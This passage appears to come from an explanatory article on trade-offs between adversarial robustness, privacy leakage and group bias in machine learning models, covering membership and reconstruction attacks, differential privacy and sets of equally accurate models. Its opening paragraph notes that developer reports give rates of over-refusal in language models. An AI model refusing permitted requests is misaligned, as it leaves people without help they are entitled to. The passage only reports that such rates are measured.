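Developers of large language models publish some of the relevant results. For example, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 covers resistance to prompt injection and a test of social bias, and the company's later reports also give rates of over-refusal. Customers can use such reports to check a finished model, but not to tell how much hardening worsened the model's other results, because that would require the same tests on a version without the hardening.

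Research papers usually compare robustness with either privacy or bias, but not both. For example, Song and colleagues measured robustness and membership leakage, while Rivas and Frank measured robustness and gaps between men and women.

### What decides a particular case

Cresswell advises developers to work with the people who will use a model or be subject to its decisions, and to rank their goals together before building it. Developers should then choose a measure for each goal and rerun all the tests after every change, rather than checking only accuracy and the property they meant to improve. For robust training, this means also training an ordinary model on the same data and comparing the two models' privacy leakage and their accuracy for each class and group. If a side effect appears, the ranking helps developers decide whether to accept it.

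Developers should first consider who might alter a model's input and why. A spam filter faces constant attempts to fool it, so robustness is very valuable. A hospital model that reads scans directly from the hospital's machines faces few such attempts, and patients could lose more from a leak revealing whose scans trained the model than they gain from robustness. In face recognition, a bank that checks its own customers' identities has good reason to resist altered images, while a company that searches strangers' photographs would be using robustness against people who alter their photographs to avoid being identified.

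The harm from a leak depends on where the training data came from. If a model is trained only on public photographs of objects, nobody is harmed when an attacker finds out which photographs were used. If it is trained on medical records, the developer should run a strong membership attack before release and prefer training methods that leak less, such as PGD with adversarial weight perturbation. Differential privacy is the safer choice when the harm would be severe, because its guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented. A developer who uses it must also check that small groups have not lost too much accuracy.

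Robustness often benefits different people from those harmed by the errors it causes. A lender gains from a model that applicants cannot manipulate, but in the income experiment, robustness reduced correct decisions more for high-earning women than for high-earning men. An average over all applicants would hide this difference.

What the developer releases determines which attacks are possible. The strongest reconstruction attacks need the model's weights, so a developer who publishes the weights of a robust face recogniser takes a larger risk than one who only lets users submit photographs and receive answers. Membership attacks can work from the answers alone, particularly if these include precise confidence scores. Returning only the top label makes these attacks harder but not impossible, since an attacker can still test how easily the label changes when a photograph is altered.

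*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of models that are almost equally accurate but make their decisions differently. An organisation that has such a set can respond to an attack by switching to a model that the attack does not fool, without retraining. However, releasing several of the models exposes more information about the training data than releasing one.

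Having several models to choose from is useful because simple models are easy to attack. Suppose the first rule of a credit model is "if the applicant owns a home, approve". An attacker who can falsify that one field can get anyone approved, whatever the remaining rules are. A second model that does not rely on home ownership would resist this attack. But each additional model an outsider sees also reveals more about the training data. On the COMPAS records, more varied sets of decision trees were more accurate under attack, but they also allowed the data to be reconstructed more accurately. An organisation can keep most of the benefit by publishing only the model in use and holding the others in reserve.
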